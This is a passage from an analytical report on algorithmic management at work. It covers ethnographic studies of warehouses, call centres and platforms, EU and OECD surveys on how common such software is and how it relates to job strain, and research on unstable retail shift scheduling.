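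Call centres also rank workers. BT advisers interviewed by Dencik and colleagues said they were timed separately on each call, the work after it, and the time before they press "ready" for the next one. One said that advisers used to start with 10 or 11 targets and that some now had as many as 16. At Teleperformance in Greece, managers compile league tables from the data, and workers hear daily how they compare with their team. The scores feed into bonuses. One BT interviewee described an older former colleague who liked to hear customers out before he started typing. He took too long on his cases and was eventually "managed out".

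Until late on, no step in his case need have looked like a decision about his job. The employer measured everyone's handling time and set them all the same sort of target, which he missed every day. By the time anyone considered whether to keep him, his file, like Denise's, would have consisted of accurate numbers. What mattered was whether the company wanted advisers who listen, and it had already settled that when it chose what to measure.

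In long-haul trucking, a version of the chain starts from a safety rule. American law limits how many hours truckers may drive, and since December 2017 most of them have had to keep electronic logs instead of paper ones, which were easy to falsify. The sociologist Karen Levy's research on the industry, as Kellogg and colleagues summarise it, found employers using fleet management systems to track fuel efficiency, idling, lane departures, location and braking patterns as well as working time. Some of this tracking also bears on safety, but fuel efficiency and idling mostly bear on cost. Trucking suggests that it may be hard to limit a system to safety, as the exclusion in the European Commission's draft guidelines would require.

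### Scores that workers cannot see

Freelancers on online platforms can be ranked and penalized without knowing what standard they have to meet. Hatim Rahman studied a large marketplace for skilled freelance work that replaced its visible star ratings with a score whose workings it kept secret. In Kellogg and colleagues' account of this and related research, workers suddenly had little idea what they were being rated on or how the platform used the result. Platforms have a reason for secrecy, since an open formula invites manipulation and inflated ratings. But secrecy leaves workers frustrated and stressed, and unlike Amazon's pickers, they cannot watch a number and speed up.

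The score matters because it determines who sees a freelancer's profile. One of Rahman's interviewees on the freelance site Upwork compared a rating to "the front door to our shop". Other research on Upwork found that the site hid the profiles of freelancers who had not worked for 30 days, and closed the accounts of some who kept submitting proposals without winning work. Closing an account is plainly a person-level decision. Hiding a profile is harder to classify, but it has much the same effect on a freelancer, because clients can no longer find them.

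### The manager's part

In both the warehouse and the call-centre studies, warnings based on a worker's record go through a human manager. EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament's research service based on documents and interviews, found that tools that assist managers in this way still often make work more intense.

Cheon and Erickson call Amazon's managers "context probers", people who look into a low number to see whether something excuses it, such as a stopped conveyor belt or a scanner that logged its user out. Workers need somebody who can correct these errors, but a manager in this role only checks the worker against the target and does not review the target itself.

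The quality of the checking depends on the manager. One interviewee said managers sometimes believed a worker's explanation for 20 missing minutes and sometimes blamed the worker anyway. The system once logged another worker as on a break for an hour when she had been working. She got the error corrected and credited her good relationship with management, which she thought other people could not count on.

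Managers are also judged by metrics. One worker described supervisors who moved hours around in the records to make their department's throughput look better. Some tasks, such as restocking a station or clearing away empty containers, involve no scanning, so the worker appears idle until someone enters the time by hand.

Amazon's managers, as workers describe them, would probably meet the standard for human review in California's privacy rules. A warning that went through one of them might well fall outside those rules, even though the worker would still have spent her shift trying to avoid that conversation with her manager.

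### Harm without a decision

Breaks illustrate how a target can do harm without anyone deciding anything. One Amazon worker told Cheon and Erickson that the rate calculation makes no allowance for the 15-minute break. A picker with a target of 200 items an hour owes 800 over four hours, so if she rests for 15 minutes, she has to pick 213 an hour for the remaining three and three-quarter hours, which is about 7 per cent faster. The increase isn't large, and the worker thought the rest was worth the extra effort for some people, but it affects everyone who takes the break.

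Long distances inside a workplace can use up workers' breaks. The journalist Emily Guendelsberger took a job in an Amazon warehouse and found, according to The New Republic, that the walk to the exit took so long that she had to turn round almost as soon as she got there. Some of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that they sat on cases of bottled water because their workstations had no chairs and the break room was far away. At BT, an adviser who leaves for a ten o'clock break at one minute past loses marks for "adherence", even if a customer kept him on the line. One BT adviser said that advisers have also lost their paid breaks altogether, a change that managers could have made without an algorithm.

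Targets and prompts also divide the work into pieces that leave less room for skill. An experienced adviser at BT knew nearly all the company's processes by heart but still had to follow the script on screen, which made his calls longer while another part of the system pressed him to shorten them. Amazon has stored goods wherever there is space. Kellogg and colleagues note that the locations follow no logic a person could learn, so workers had no way to find an item when the software failed. The division of work goes furthest on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the company's marketplace for very small online tasks. Most tasks pay so little that earnings average one or two dollars an hour. A few pay much better but disappear within moments, and workers keep watching for them.

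Newer AI tools may raise the pace again. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, spoke to six outsourced workers in the Philippines and a representative of a workers' association. One call-centre agent said he used to answer at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now answers 30 before lunch. He works with an AI assistant that brings up the caller's details and suggests what to do, and he has five to seven minutes for each call, which is consistent with his current figure. But the earlier figure comes from a different job at another company, where the calls may have been harder. He also said the assistant was helpful.

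Workers' isolation from each other is a recurring finding. Amazon's pickers seldom talk to each other on shift, which is partly why they learn how the tracking works from strangers online. A Teleperformance worker in Greece said that the constant comparison made everyone perform for themselves, and another said that his supervisor was the only colleague he had a relationship with. Workers who do not know each other will find it harder to object together. *Weaponizing the Workplace* draws on 42 interviews with workers and on court documents to examine the union drive at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. It concludes that an employer can also turn the ordinary tools of algorithmic management against a union.

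### Data about somebody else

In most of these cases the employer records something about the worker, but Karen Levy and Solon Barocas studied shops where the important data is about customers. In what they call "refractive surveillance", a firm watches its customers and uses what it learns to manage its staff.

The clearest example is just-in-time scheduling, which uses forecasts based on past customer traffic, till records and the weather. In a 2024 briefing on automated management, McDonald, Laundon and Williams cite Levy and Barocas for the finding that these schedules can give people shorter shifts in patterns that make little sense to them, or even to their managers. Of the fieldwork, this is the closest to Denise's rota. According to the same briefing, scheduling software can also tell people about available work further ahead and make it easier to swap shifts, which may spare them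 last-minute cancellations.

Customers can also supervise workers. Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* describes research by Aiha Nguyen and Eve Zelickson on people who use doorbell cameras to monitor couriers, give them instructions and punish them. It also reports that Diana Enriquez and Janet Vertesi, who analysed interviews with gig workers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon, found that the platforms automate parts of a middle manager's job and leave much of the rest to the workers, who have to work out their own costs and equipment and ask other drivers online how to do better. This work is unpaid, and it would be hard to trace to a particular decision because it is work the company has stopped doing.

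### Workers who see it differently

Many workers give fieldworkers more favourable accounts. Lindsey Cameron found that some Uber drivers felt the app gave them autonomy. In Kellogg and colleagues' summary, these drivers used the choices they made at each stage of the work to raise their earnings and turn scattered rides into a continuous stream. Some saw the company as an ally. Other studies of platform work also find people who value its flexibility and variety, though they often complain of low pay, isolation and tiredness. The favourable and critical accounts are compatible, since a driver can be glad to start work when she likes and still resent not knowing where a passenger is going until she has accepted the ride.

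Vallas and colleagues found highly coercive control at Amazon, which they attribute to algorithms applied to people in precarious jobs. They also found that many workers cooperated willingly, and concluded that Amazon's system lasts largely because different methods work on different groups. A study of Amazon's oldest warehouse in Poland, *Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism*, likewise argues that alienating work has a positive side for workers. Researchers seldom mention this positive side, according to the study, but the company's control is hard to explain without it. Such consent is weak evidence that conditions are good, because someone whose last job was worse may accept poor ones. But it is evidence against accounts in which the software simply coerces everyone.

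Then there are the workers who beat the system, or at least play it. Cheon and Erickson collected a number of what workers call tricks:

- A picker who gets a route with widely scattered items logs out for five minutes, until the system gives the route to somebody else.
- A stower with ten copies of the same book scans a book and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts the whole pile in at once.
- Pickers open a menu screen before they go to the toilet, because the time spent on it doesn't count as a gap between scans.
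- Friends at neighbouring stations scan an item for each other, so that neither builds up time off task.

These tricks take some ingenuity, and workers are proud of them. Cheon and Erickson compare them to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a machine shop in the 1970s, where men became so absorbed in beating the quota that they worked harder than anyone had forced them to. Most of the Amazon tricks raise the worker's rate, which is also what management wants. The first one also leaves a colleague with the scattered route. If enough people inflate their numbers, an employer that sets targets from past performance could set them higher than anyone can reach without tricks. The interviews don't establish that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about treating rate data as evidence that a target is achievable.

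Workers can also fare better under software than under a human boss. Several of the Amazon workers would have been better off if their records had depended less on whether a particular manager liked them. Research that Kellogg and colleagues cite found that companies with algorithmic systems for settling disputes with workers sometimes followed due process more closely than companies that relied on personal relationships. Clients on online labour platforms initially discriminated against freelancers from poorer countries, but data on the quality of each person's work allowed those freelancers to overcome it. The stricter rules tend to cover such rating systems, even though this one helped the people the rules are meant to protect. However, Kellogg and colleagues also report that some customers rate workers with a bias that no manager has to answer for.

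### Software or management

Dencik and colleagues found that call-centre workers mostly do not blame the technology, but "see through" it to the company's culture, its business model and their relations with managers. Many had worked for BT for over 15 years and remembered statistics and monitoring from long before the latest systems. They complained that there is now more of it and that it covers more parts of the job. One of the Amazon workers similarly said that the trouble came from certain managers who used the tracking to give people a hard time.

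BT also developed, for its engineers, the repair-job algorithm that Adams-Prassl praises, so the company seems to have got on much better with one group of workers than with another. Perhaps the engineers were harder to replace, or their job gave them more bargaining power. The two accounts come from different researchers with different aims, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Vili Lehdonvirta compared platforms that offer similar kinds of online piecework. On Mechanical Turk, workers compete for each task and have to be constantly available. CloudFactory runs more like an assembly line and controls how much work each person gets through, which reduced competition and let people choose their hours more freely. Kellogg and colleagues similarly report that managers at a digital marketing agency who talked through the monitoring data with their staff reduced stress and helped them learn from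 it.

The warehouse evidence is weaker on this point because so much of it comes from Amazon. *At the Mercy of the Market (2025)* argues that this focus leaves it unclear whether the harsh conditions come from competition for online shoppers or from something else, and sets out to compare different types of warehouse. If competition for next-day delivery drives the pace, a warehouse with paper lists and a demanding supervisor might be nearly as exhausting. The fieldwork can still show that scanners let an employer notice a five-minute gap in one worker's day, among hundreds of workers, and ask her about it, which a supervisor on foot could do only occasionally.

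## Representative surveys of workers and employers

Researchers have to ask a random sample of workers the same questions to find out how many people work under a pick rate or an automated rota. Two large European surveys did this in 2024, and both asked mainly about software that organises work.

Eurofound runs the European Working Conditions Survey. For the 2024 edition, interviewers met 36,644 working people in 35 countries between February and November, usually for about 40 minutes each (Eurofound, *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 2025). They met in people's homes or in neutral places, never at work, so respondents could criticise an employer without a manager overhearing.

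The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, runs the other survey, AIM-WORK. Interviewers telephoned random mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries from late October 2024 to January 2025 and reached 70,316 people aged 16 to 65. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results.

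### How common each practice is

Eurofound asked people how far a computer program allocates their tasks, monitors their performance and determines when they have to work. Its *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) counts only those who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". AIM-WORK had eight yes-or-no questions about what a device does automatically. The table puts the AIM-WORK answers beside the figures for employees from Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026). A dash means the survey had no comparable question.

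| What the software does | Eurofound, employees | AIM-WORK, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sets working hours | 10% | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 18% | 21% |
| Monitors performance | 19% | – |
| Awards points or prizes | – | 13% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | – | 12% |
| Gives instructions that the worker must follow | – | 10% |
| Could cancel shifts after a low score | – | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | – | 5% |
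| Hands out work according to customer ratings | – | 4% |

The table has no AIM-WORK row for performance monitoring because Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues treat the recording of workers separately. Recording is much more common than anything in the table. Employers digitally record the hours of 37 per cent of EU workers and the entries and exits of 36 per cent, and use cameras to monitor the activities of 14 per cent, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). Many employers therefore already hold data that they could later use to rate workers, even if they now use it only for payroll.

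Exposure varies a great deal between industries. Eurofound (2025) reported in its first findings that 35 per cent of workers in finance said a program monitors their performance, and 34 per cent said one allocates their tasks. Automated scheduling is most common in transport, at 18 per cent. All three are rare in agriculture. These figures include the self-employed, who slightly lower the overall shares, to 17 per cent for monitoring and 16 per cent for task allocation.

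In shops, hotels and restaurants, 9 per cent of workers report automated scheduling, just below the average. This is surprising, because the fieldwork on just-in-time scheduling comes largely from shops. Perhaps many shop workers deal only with the manager who hands out the rota and don't know that a forecast produced it.

In AIM-WORK, people whose only digital tool at work is a phone or tablet report the most of the eight practices, averaging 1.62 against 0.95 for all workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think employers are copying the way delivery apps manage couriers. Rates are also high in call centres, where a device allocates tasks to 35 per cent of staff and sets the speed of work for 15 per cent. These figures come from 69 people, so the first could easily be ten points too high or too low.

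Surveys that target workplaces likely to use algorithmic management find much higher rates of it. *Computer in command* (2024), a survey by the Brussels think tank FEPS and its Nordic partners, covers more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76 per cent reported at least one form of algorithmic management. They also reported less autonomy, a greater workload, more stress and more worry about their jobs. The sample excludes workers outside unions, so the 76 per cent figure is a poor estimate for the workforce as a whole. It does suggest that an average of 10 or 20 per cent can hide workplaces where software manages most workers.

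Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that a program decides some elements of the job for 26 per cent of workers. Just over half of them, or 15 per cent of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with the program's decisions. Roughly one worker in nine therefore has software deciding part of the job and no clear way to object.

### Why scheduling is 24 per cent in one survey and 10 in the other

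One of the two scheduling figures is more than twice the other, most likely because the surveys worded their questions differently. Growth can't explain the gap, since the interviews took place within a year of each other and overlapped by a few weeks.

AIM-WORK asked, "Are your rosters or shift hours automatically allocated to you via a device", and gave a computer, tablet, smartphone or app as examples. Someone whose manager writes the rota by hand and publishes it in an app could reasonably say yes. Eurofound asked the stricter question of whether a program determines when people have to work, and did not count people who answered "to a small extent". AIM-WORK offered no intermediate answer.

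The results for task allocation support this reading. The two surveys are much closer on that question, at 21 per cent in AIM-WORK and 16 per cent in Eurofound's count of all workers. Other differences between the surveys, such as telephone versus face-to-face interviews, would affect both questions. But workers commonly receive a rota on a phone even where no software has composed it, so the phrase "via a device" probably inflates the scheduling figure more than the task allocation figure.

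The populations also differ slightly. AIM-WORK includes people without a job who had one in the previous 12 months, while Eurofound interviewed only people aged up to 74 who had worked in the past week. This difference is unlikely to account for more than a percentage point or two.

The 24 per cent is best read as the share of workers who get their hours through software, and the 10 per cent as the share who think software decides them. Only the smaller group clearly falls under algorithmic management, although many in the larger group may have a manager who uses a forecasting program they don't know about. Denise would probably answer yes to both questions. She might answer no to the AIM-WORK question on speed, because her scanner only measures her against a target the company chose. If other pickers reason like this, the 5 per cent figure for speed is too low.

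### What firms report

Employers report much higher figures than workers do. In the OECD's survey of 6,047 firms, an average of 79 per cent of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain had adopted algorithmic management tools. The figure was 90 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in Japan, according to a summary by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues. More than three-quarters of American firms used at least ten of the 15 types of tool on the OECD's list, while most European firms used three to five and most Japanese firms used one.

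Algorithmic management appears more common in surveys of firms than in surveys of workers partly because a firm counts as a user even if it applies the software to only some of its staff. If ten firms each have 100 staff, and eight of them use scheduling software for 20 people each, then 80 per cent of firms use algorithmic management but only 16 per cent of workers experience it. The OECD's definition is also broad. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that it puts a company that only records working time digitally in the same class as one that combines intrusive surveillance with automated instructions and ratings.

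Other European totals are just as hard to compare. EPRS gives figures of 51.3 per cent of workers, from a Eurobarometer poll, and 14.5 per cent of firms, from a 2024 enterprise survey. Euronews (2025) reports on a study for the European Commission by the Lithuanian agency Visionary Analytics, in which a quarter of workplaces had automated decisions that managers used to make.

EPRS also cites Eurofound's own survey, in which 42.3 per cent of workers were affected, ranging from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark. This is hard to reconcile with Eurofound's other numbers. The shares for monitoring, task allocation and scheduling add up to about 44 per cent, so a total of 42.3 per cent on the same basis would mean that hardly anyone experienced more than one of them. That is implausible, because monitoring and task allocation cluster in the same industries. The 42.3 per cent figure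 probably includes people who answered "to a small extent".

The surveys therefore support almost any estimate between 15 and 80 per cent for the share of firms that a broad legal trigger would cover. The firm-level figures matter most for judging the burden on business, but workers' answers are a better guide to harm. No more than a quarter of workers report any one practice.

American firms in the OECD survey were also more likely than European ones to use software to sanction workers. Most of the managers surveyed thought the tools improved their decisions. But many were unsure who was accountable for the results, could not easily follow a tool's logic, or thought it did not protect workers' health adequately. Managers have little reason to exaggerate the health concern to a surveyor, so it deserves some weight. Their difficulty following a tool's logic is a problem for any rule that relies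 on human review, such as California's privacy rules.

### Links with job strain

In its October analysis, Eurofound compares employees who report each of the three practices with those who do not. It uses the concept of job strain, in which the demands of a job exceed the resources it gives the worker, such as autonomy, support from the organisation and the chance to use skills. Eurofound places each employee on a range from highly strained jobs to well-resourced ones.

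Employees under algorithmic management report higher demands of almost every kind. The widest gaps are in workload, time pressure and emotional demands. They are also more likely to say that performance targets or machines set their pace, and they report more physical risks and more financial and job insecurity. The results for resources are mixed.

Job strain is most strongly linked to automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least to automated task allocation. Monitoring also has the most consistent link with poorer health and well-being. Existing law does not closely match these findings. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, the AI Act covers AI systems that monitor performance but may not cover scheduling, which has about as strong a link with strain.

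Eurofound then looks at people already in strained jobs, where the results are odder. To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose employees with neither strain nor monitoring average 30 on a 100-point exhaustion scale. Strain alone adds 20 points and monitoring alone adds 2, so employees with both would average 52 if the effects added up. If they average 54 instead, monitoring adds 4 points to the exhaustion of strained employees, 2 more than it adds for others.

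Eurofound finds an extra association of this kind for performance monitoring. Monitored employees in strained jobs report more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement with their work than monitoring or job strain alone would predict. Eurofound describes this extra association as small. Automated task allocation makes no difference to people in strained jobs, while strained employees with automated scheduling do slightly better than those without it.

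The two scheduling results are compatible. Employees with automated schedules more often have strained jobs, but among employees whose jobs are strained, automated scheduling seems to soften the consequences a little. This is plausible because a nurse on an exhausting ward, for example, may prefer software that publishes her shifts six weeks ahead to a manager who phones staff the night before.

The softening effect may equally be chance. Eurofound calls it marginally significant, which by convention means that a result at least this strong would occur 5 to 10 per cent of the time if there were no effect. With three practices and at least three outcomes, one such result is close to what chance would produce. The finding shouldn't count for much until another study replicates it.

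Eurofound's scheduling question groups a program that publishes a stable rota six weeks ahead with one that moves a worker's Thursday shift to Saturday at short notice, because both determine when people have to work. If the first kind helps workers and the second hurts them, the average will understate the harm of late changes. A rule that covered all scheduling software would have the same flaw. Surveys of shift workers that ask how much notice they get are better placed to separate the two.

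### Pace, instructions and combinations

AIM-WORK can separate practices that Eurofound's three questions combine. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used it to examine how specific practices relate to a range of working conditions in all 27 countries. Overall, algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. Software that directs how people carry out their tasks and how fast has the strongest association with lost discretion and intensified work.

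This result need not contradict Eurofound's finding that the association was weakest for task allocation, because giving someone the next job is different from telling them how to do it and how long it may take. The BT engineers whose repair jobs came from an algorithm kept a say in their schedules, while the BT call-centre advisers had to read from a script under time pressure. Eurofound's question about allocation would have covered the engineers' jobs but not the advisers' script. Eurofound also found that targets and machines set the pace for a larger share of employees under algorithmic management than of other employees, which fits well with the result for pace.

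Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler comparison and found very little. They used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to occur together, to sort the eight practices into two loose groups. The first, which they call algorithmic direction, consists mainly of automatic schedules and instructions, with a weaker link to task allocation. The second, algorithmic evaluation, consists mainly of rankings, rewards and customer ratings.

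The two groups roughly match the distinction between organising work and judging people, which is some evidence that the distinction reflects a real difference in how employers use software. However, the speed of work is about equally associated with both groups, presumably because employers use targets both to direct workers and to rate them.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues note that the correlations between these groups and working conditions were close to zero. A correlation of 1 would mean that two things always move together, and 0 that they have no tendency to do so. Algorithmic direction had a correlation of 0.03 with stress, –0.04 with autonomy and 0.07 with night work. Algorithmic evaluation had a correlation of –0.01 with stress.

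Small correlations can hide serious effects on a few people, though. Suppose a device sets the pace of work for 5 per cent of workers, and half of them are highly stressed, compared with a quarter of everyone else. High stress would be twice as common among workers paced by the device, yet the correlation across all workers would be only about 0.12. The direction group also combines pace-setting with automatic scheduling, which is nearly five times as common and may often be harmless. Examining practices individually, as Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani do, is therefore better. Still, a correlation of 0.03 leaves room for at most a modest problem in the workforce as a whole.

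Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani also find that the negative associations tend to build up when several practices fall on the same worker. The main AIM-WORK report has a similar result. It divides workers by how many kinds of monitoring and algorithmic management they face together, and finds clearly worse conditions in two groups:

- Some 7 per cent of workers have software that directs them and devices that track where they are. These jobs are common in transport, logistics and mining.
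- About 2 per cent face every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once.

Both groups report more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. Another 9 per cent, many of them in finance and insurance, work under software that monitors their computer activity and automatically evaluates them. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues find no significant harm to their working conditions. This casts doubt on where the rules now draw the line, because the stricter rules are about automatic evaluation of a named person. But insurance clerks and lorry drivers differ in so many ways that the software may explain little of the difference in their working conditions.

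The build-up of tools in a workplace matters for how a trigger works. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a rota program, a location tracker and a pace-setting device would each be tested separately, even if together they wore a worker out without leading to a decision about that person. A yearly assessment of the kind Adams-Prassl proposes could look at their joint effect on the workforce, provided the employer did one assessment for the whole workplace instead of one for each product.

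### Central and Eastern Europe

Another paper using AIM-WORK, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), finds that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management go with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in the Central and Eastern member states. In Western countries, the results for job quality are generally neutral. The researchers conclude that labour market institutions are key to preventing harm.

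High exposure alone does not explain the split. Spain and Poland have the most algorithmic management in the EU, even after Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues adjust for industry, occupation, firm size and the digital tools people use. In Spain a device allocates hours to 32 per cent of workers, and 16 per cent could automatically lose shifts after a low score, the highest share in any country. If the software alone caused the harm, the harm should be at least as clear among Spanish workers as among Polish ones. The paper presumably counts Spain as Western, and Spain may be an exception to what it says is "generally" true.

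Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues find slightly more algorithmic management in workplaces with a union, so unions do not seem to work by keeping the software out. If unions and collective agreements protect workers, they probably do so by influencing how employers use it. This fits with Eurofound's observation that support and autonomy can soften the software's effects.

Another possible explanation is that factories and warehouses in Central and Eastern Europe do more of the routine manual work that is easiest to pace. The paper finds that routine manual workers face more monitoring and more routinised work. Lower wages in the region may also leave people less able to quit a bad job. The GDPR applies equally in Warsaw and Paris, so differences in EU law can't be the reason, although enforcement may vary.

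An employer group could cite this result as evidence that Western Europe doesn't need new rules because its existing arrangements work, while a union could cite it as evidence that protection works and that the EU should extend it to the workers who lack it. Both readings assume that institutions are the cause, which a comparison of a few dozen countries at one moment can't establish. The comparison does weaken the idea that the harm is built into the software. A trigger for oversight based only on the product would classify the same rota program identically in both halves of the continent.

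### What a single interview cannot show

All the worker surveys here are cross-sectional, meaning each person answered once. They can show that monitoring and strain are correlated, but not that monitoring came first. An employer may install a tracker because a department is already overstretched and missing its deadlines.

The kind of job can also produce a link between monitoring and job strain when monitoring has no effect. In an invented firm with 100 call-centre advisers and 900 office workers, half of the advisers and a fifth of the office workers have strained jobs, whether or not they are monitored. The firm monitors 80 of the advisers but only 90 of the office workers. As a result, 34 per cent of monitored workers have strained jobs, against 21 per cent of the others. The 13-point difference arises entirely because call-centre jobs are both more stressful and more often monitored.

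Researchers can remove much of this distortion by comparing people in the same occupation and industry, but not all of it, since a badly run call centre may buy more software than a well-run one. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues warn that their correlations don't account for industry, occupation or country, and that doing so could weaken the links further.

Eurofound's results allow a partial check of whether the type of job explains these links with strain. Performance monitoring and automated task allocation are most common in the same sectors (finance, information and communications, and transport) and the same occupations. If the type of job explained everything, both practices should have about the same link with strain, but monitoring has a much stronger one. Scheduling is spread more evenly across occupations than either, which makes it harder to attribute its link to a few stressful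 occupations. These patterns make a purely coincidental link less likely, but they are not proof, because monitored and unmonitored clerks may still work for very different employers.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. People who burn out under a harsh target leave, so the interviewer talks to their replacements instead. Other workers don't know what their employer records, as some of the Amazon workers didn't at first. If many of them say that nobody monitors them, the comparison group includes monitored workers and the difference shrinks. But unhappy workers may notice monitoring more and also rate everything else worse, which would widen the difference.

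These surveys also describe conditions in 2024, so they would miss an AI assistant that a firm has since put on every agent's screen. Interviewing the same people before and after an employer introduces a tool would address several of these problems, but it is expensive and firms rarely announce their plans in time.

### Comparison with decisions about individuals

None of these surveys allows a direct comparison between software that organises work and software that helps to hire, promote or dismiss people. Neither AIM-WORK's eight questions nor Eurofound's three cover hiring, promotion or dismissal. The closest item is about shifts being cancelled automatically after a low score, and the 7 per cent who answered yes said only that this could happen to them.

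Adding a question would not fully solve the problem. Job applicants screened out by software usually have no way of knowing it. Eurofound interviews only people in work, so it misses people who have just lost their jobs. AIM-WORK includes people who worked at some point in the previous year, but it asks what their last job was like, not what part software played in ending it.

The worker surveys show that process-level software is common and that some kinds, especially monitoring and pace-setting, are associated with worse conditions. They can't show whether the rota or the dismissal flag harms more people like Denise.

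The surveys also do not separate AI from other software. Both ask about programs or devices, which is sensible because a worker can't tell whether a schedule comes from a trained model or a fixed formula. But this means nobody can tell from the surveys how many of the 19 per cent whose performance a program monitors would come under the AI Act, since programs that only follow rules fall outside it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues find that people who use AI tools at work are no more likely than average to be under algorithmic management. Those tools are mostly chatbots that workers choose to open.

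Employers can better say than workers what software their firms use in dismissals. The OECD's questions about sanctions come closest to covering this, but they record whether a firm has such a tool, not how many people have lost pay or a job because of it.

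## Studies of unpredictable schedules

Researchers in the United States have closely studied rotas that change at short notice, which Eurofound's survey could not separate from stable ones. Most of this work covers shops and restaurants, where just-in-time scheduling is routine. The researchers ask workers how much notice they get and how often their shifts change, and have also compared workers before and after an employer or a city changed its scheduling rules.

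### From forecast to shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retailer decides how many people a shop needs each week. The finance department starts with the shop's sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year. One formula adjusts the figure for business trends and the weather, and another converts it into hours of labour. Software then allocates the hours, first to full-time staff and then to part-timers, according to when they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the shop can give them, so the software gives many people a few hours each.

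Many awkward shifts come from matching staff to demand over short intervals. In a hypothetical clothes shop, the software assigns one assistant for every 15 customers an hour, with a minimum of two. Its forecast for a Tuesday looks like this:

| Time | Customers an hour | Assistants needed | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 60 | 4 | 8 |
| 14:00–17:00 | 25 | 2 | 6 |
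| 17:00–19:00 | 55 | 4 | 8 |

Two people working all day cover 18 of the 26 hours, and the other eight fall in two separate peaks. If the shop brings in two more people from noon until closing, it pays for six hours of work it doesn't need. It can avoid that cost by giving four people two hours each, or by asking two people to work a split shift, covering both peaks with an unpaid three-hour gap in between.

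On Monday the weather forecast changes to rain, and the software lowers its evening estimate from 55 customers an hour to 30, so two assistants are now enough. At €14 an hour, the shop saves €56 by cancelling the two extra evening shifts, and two people lose €28 each with a day's notice. They lose the shifts because they were on the rota for the hours that the new forecast removed, and the software has not evaluated either of them.

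Employers give short notice for the same reason. Forecasts improve as the day approaches, so an employer that waits can match staff to customers more closely. On-call shifts are the most extreme case, because the worker keeps the evening free and learns a few hours beforehand whether she will work.

An employer could set a minimum shift length, forbid split shifts or freeze the rota two weeks ahead, but each limit would mean paying for some quiet hours. Without such limits, workers have more control over when they don't work than over when they do. At the clothing chain Gap, which Williams and colleagues studied, managers took care to respect the times when staff said they were unavailable, but staff often could not decide when they would work.

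### The instability ratio

A common measure of these swings is the instability ratio. It is the difference between the most and fewest hours a person worked in any week of the past month, divided by the person's usual weekly hours.

| Week | Hours | Pay | Compared with a usual week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | €308 | +€28 |
| 2 | 12 | €168 | –€112 |
| 3 | 28 | €392 | +€112 |
| 4 | 18 | €252 | –€28 |

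His ratio is (28 – 12) ÷ 20, or 0.8. He earns €1,120 over the month, the same as four steady weeks would have paid. But if rent and bills cost €200 a week, he is €32 short in the second week and may have to borrow until the third week's pay arrives.

Marek's hours vary more than most people's. Williams and colleagues cite a 2016 representative survey in which 80 per cent of American hourly workers reported fluctuating hours, with swings averaging 38 per cent of their usual week. Among retail workers aged 26 to 32, the average was 48 per cent. Denise usually worked 32 hours a week, but in her bad month she worked 24, 32, 24 and 16, a swing of 50 per cent.

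The ratio does not reflect which days people work, how much notice they get, or whether they choose their hours. Someone who works 20 hours every week scores zero, even if the days change each week with only two days' notice. A student who gives away shifts before her exams scores high, even though she chose to work less. Cases like hers are probably a minority, since only 17 per cent of hourly workers in the 2016 survey said that they decided how many hours they worked.

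### Surveys of shop and restaurant workers

The largest body of evidence comes from the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, who run the Shift Project survey. They recruit hourly workers through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at people who list a particular large chain as their employer. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2018) made the project known. A journal published it in 2019 with a sample of 27,792 workers.

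*How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett 2026), a review of research on scheduling laws, gives figures for 2023 to 2025 on workers in food service, retail, logistics and hospitality. Of these workers, 59 per cent regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. Employers had changed the timing of a shift for 63 per cent and cancelled one for 15 per cent. Some 42 per cent had closed the premises at night and opened them the next morning ("clopening"), and 26 per cent had worked an on-call shift. Nearly nine in ten had experienced at least one of these.

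People with these schedules are worse off in several ways. In the 2018 study, according to the Russell Sage Foundation, 64 per cent of workers whose employer had cancelled a shift had symptoms of psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. Among those with cancelled shifts, 82 per cent slept poorly, compared with 72 per cent of the others, and 43 per cent were unhappy, compared with 26 per cent.

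Low wages were also linked to distress, poor sleep and unhappiness, but unstable schedules had a much stronger link with all three. Part of the reason may be that hourly staff at large chains earn fairly similar wages, which makes the effects of pay harder to detect in a survey. The weaker link doesn't show that pay matters little to someone earning €14 an hour.

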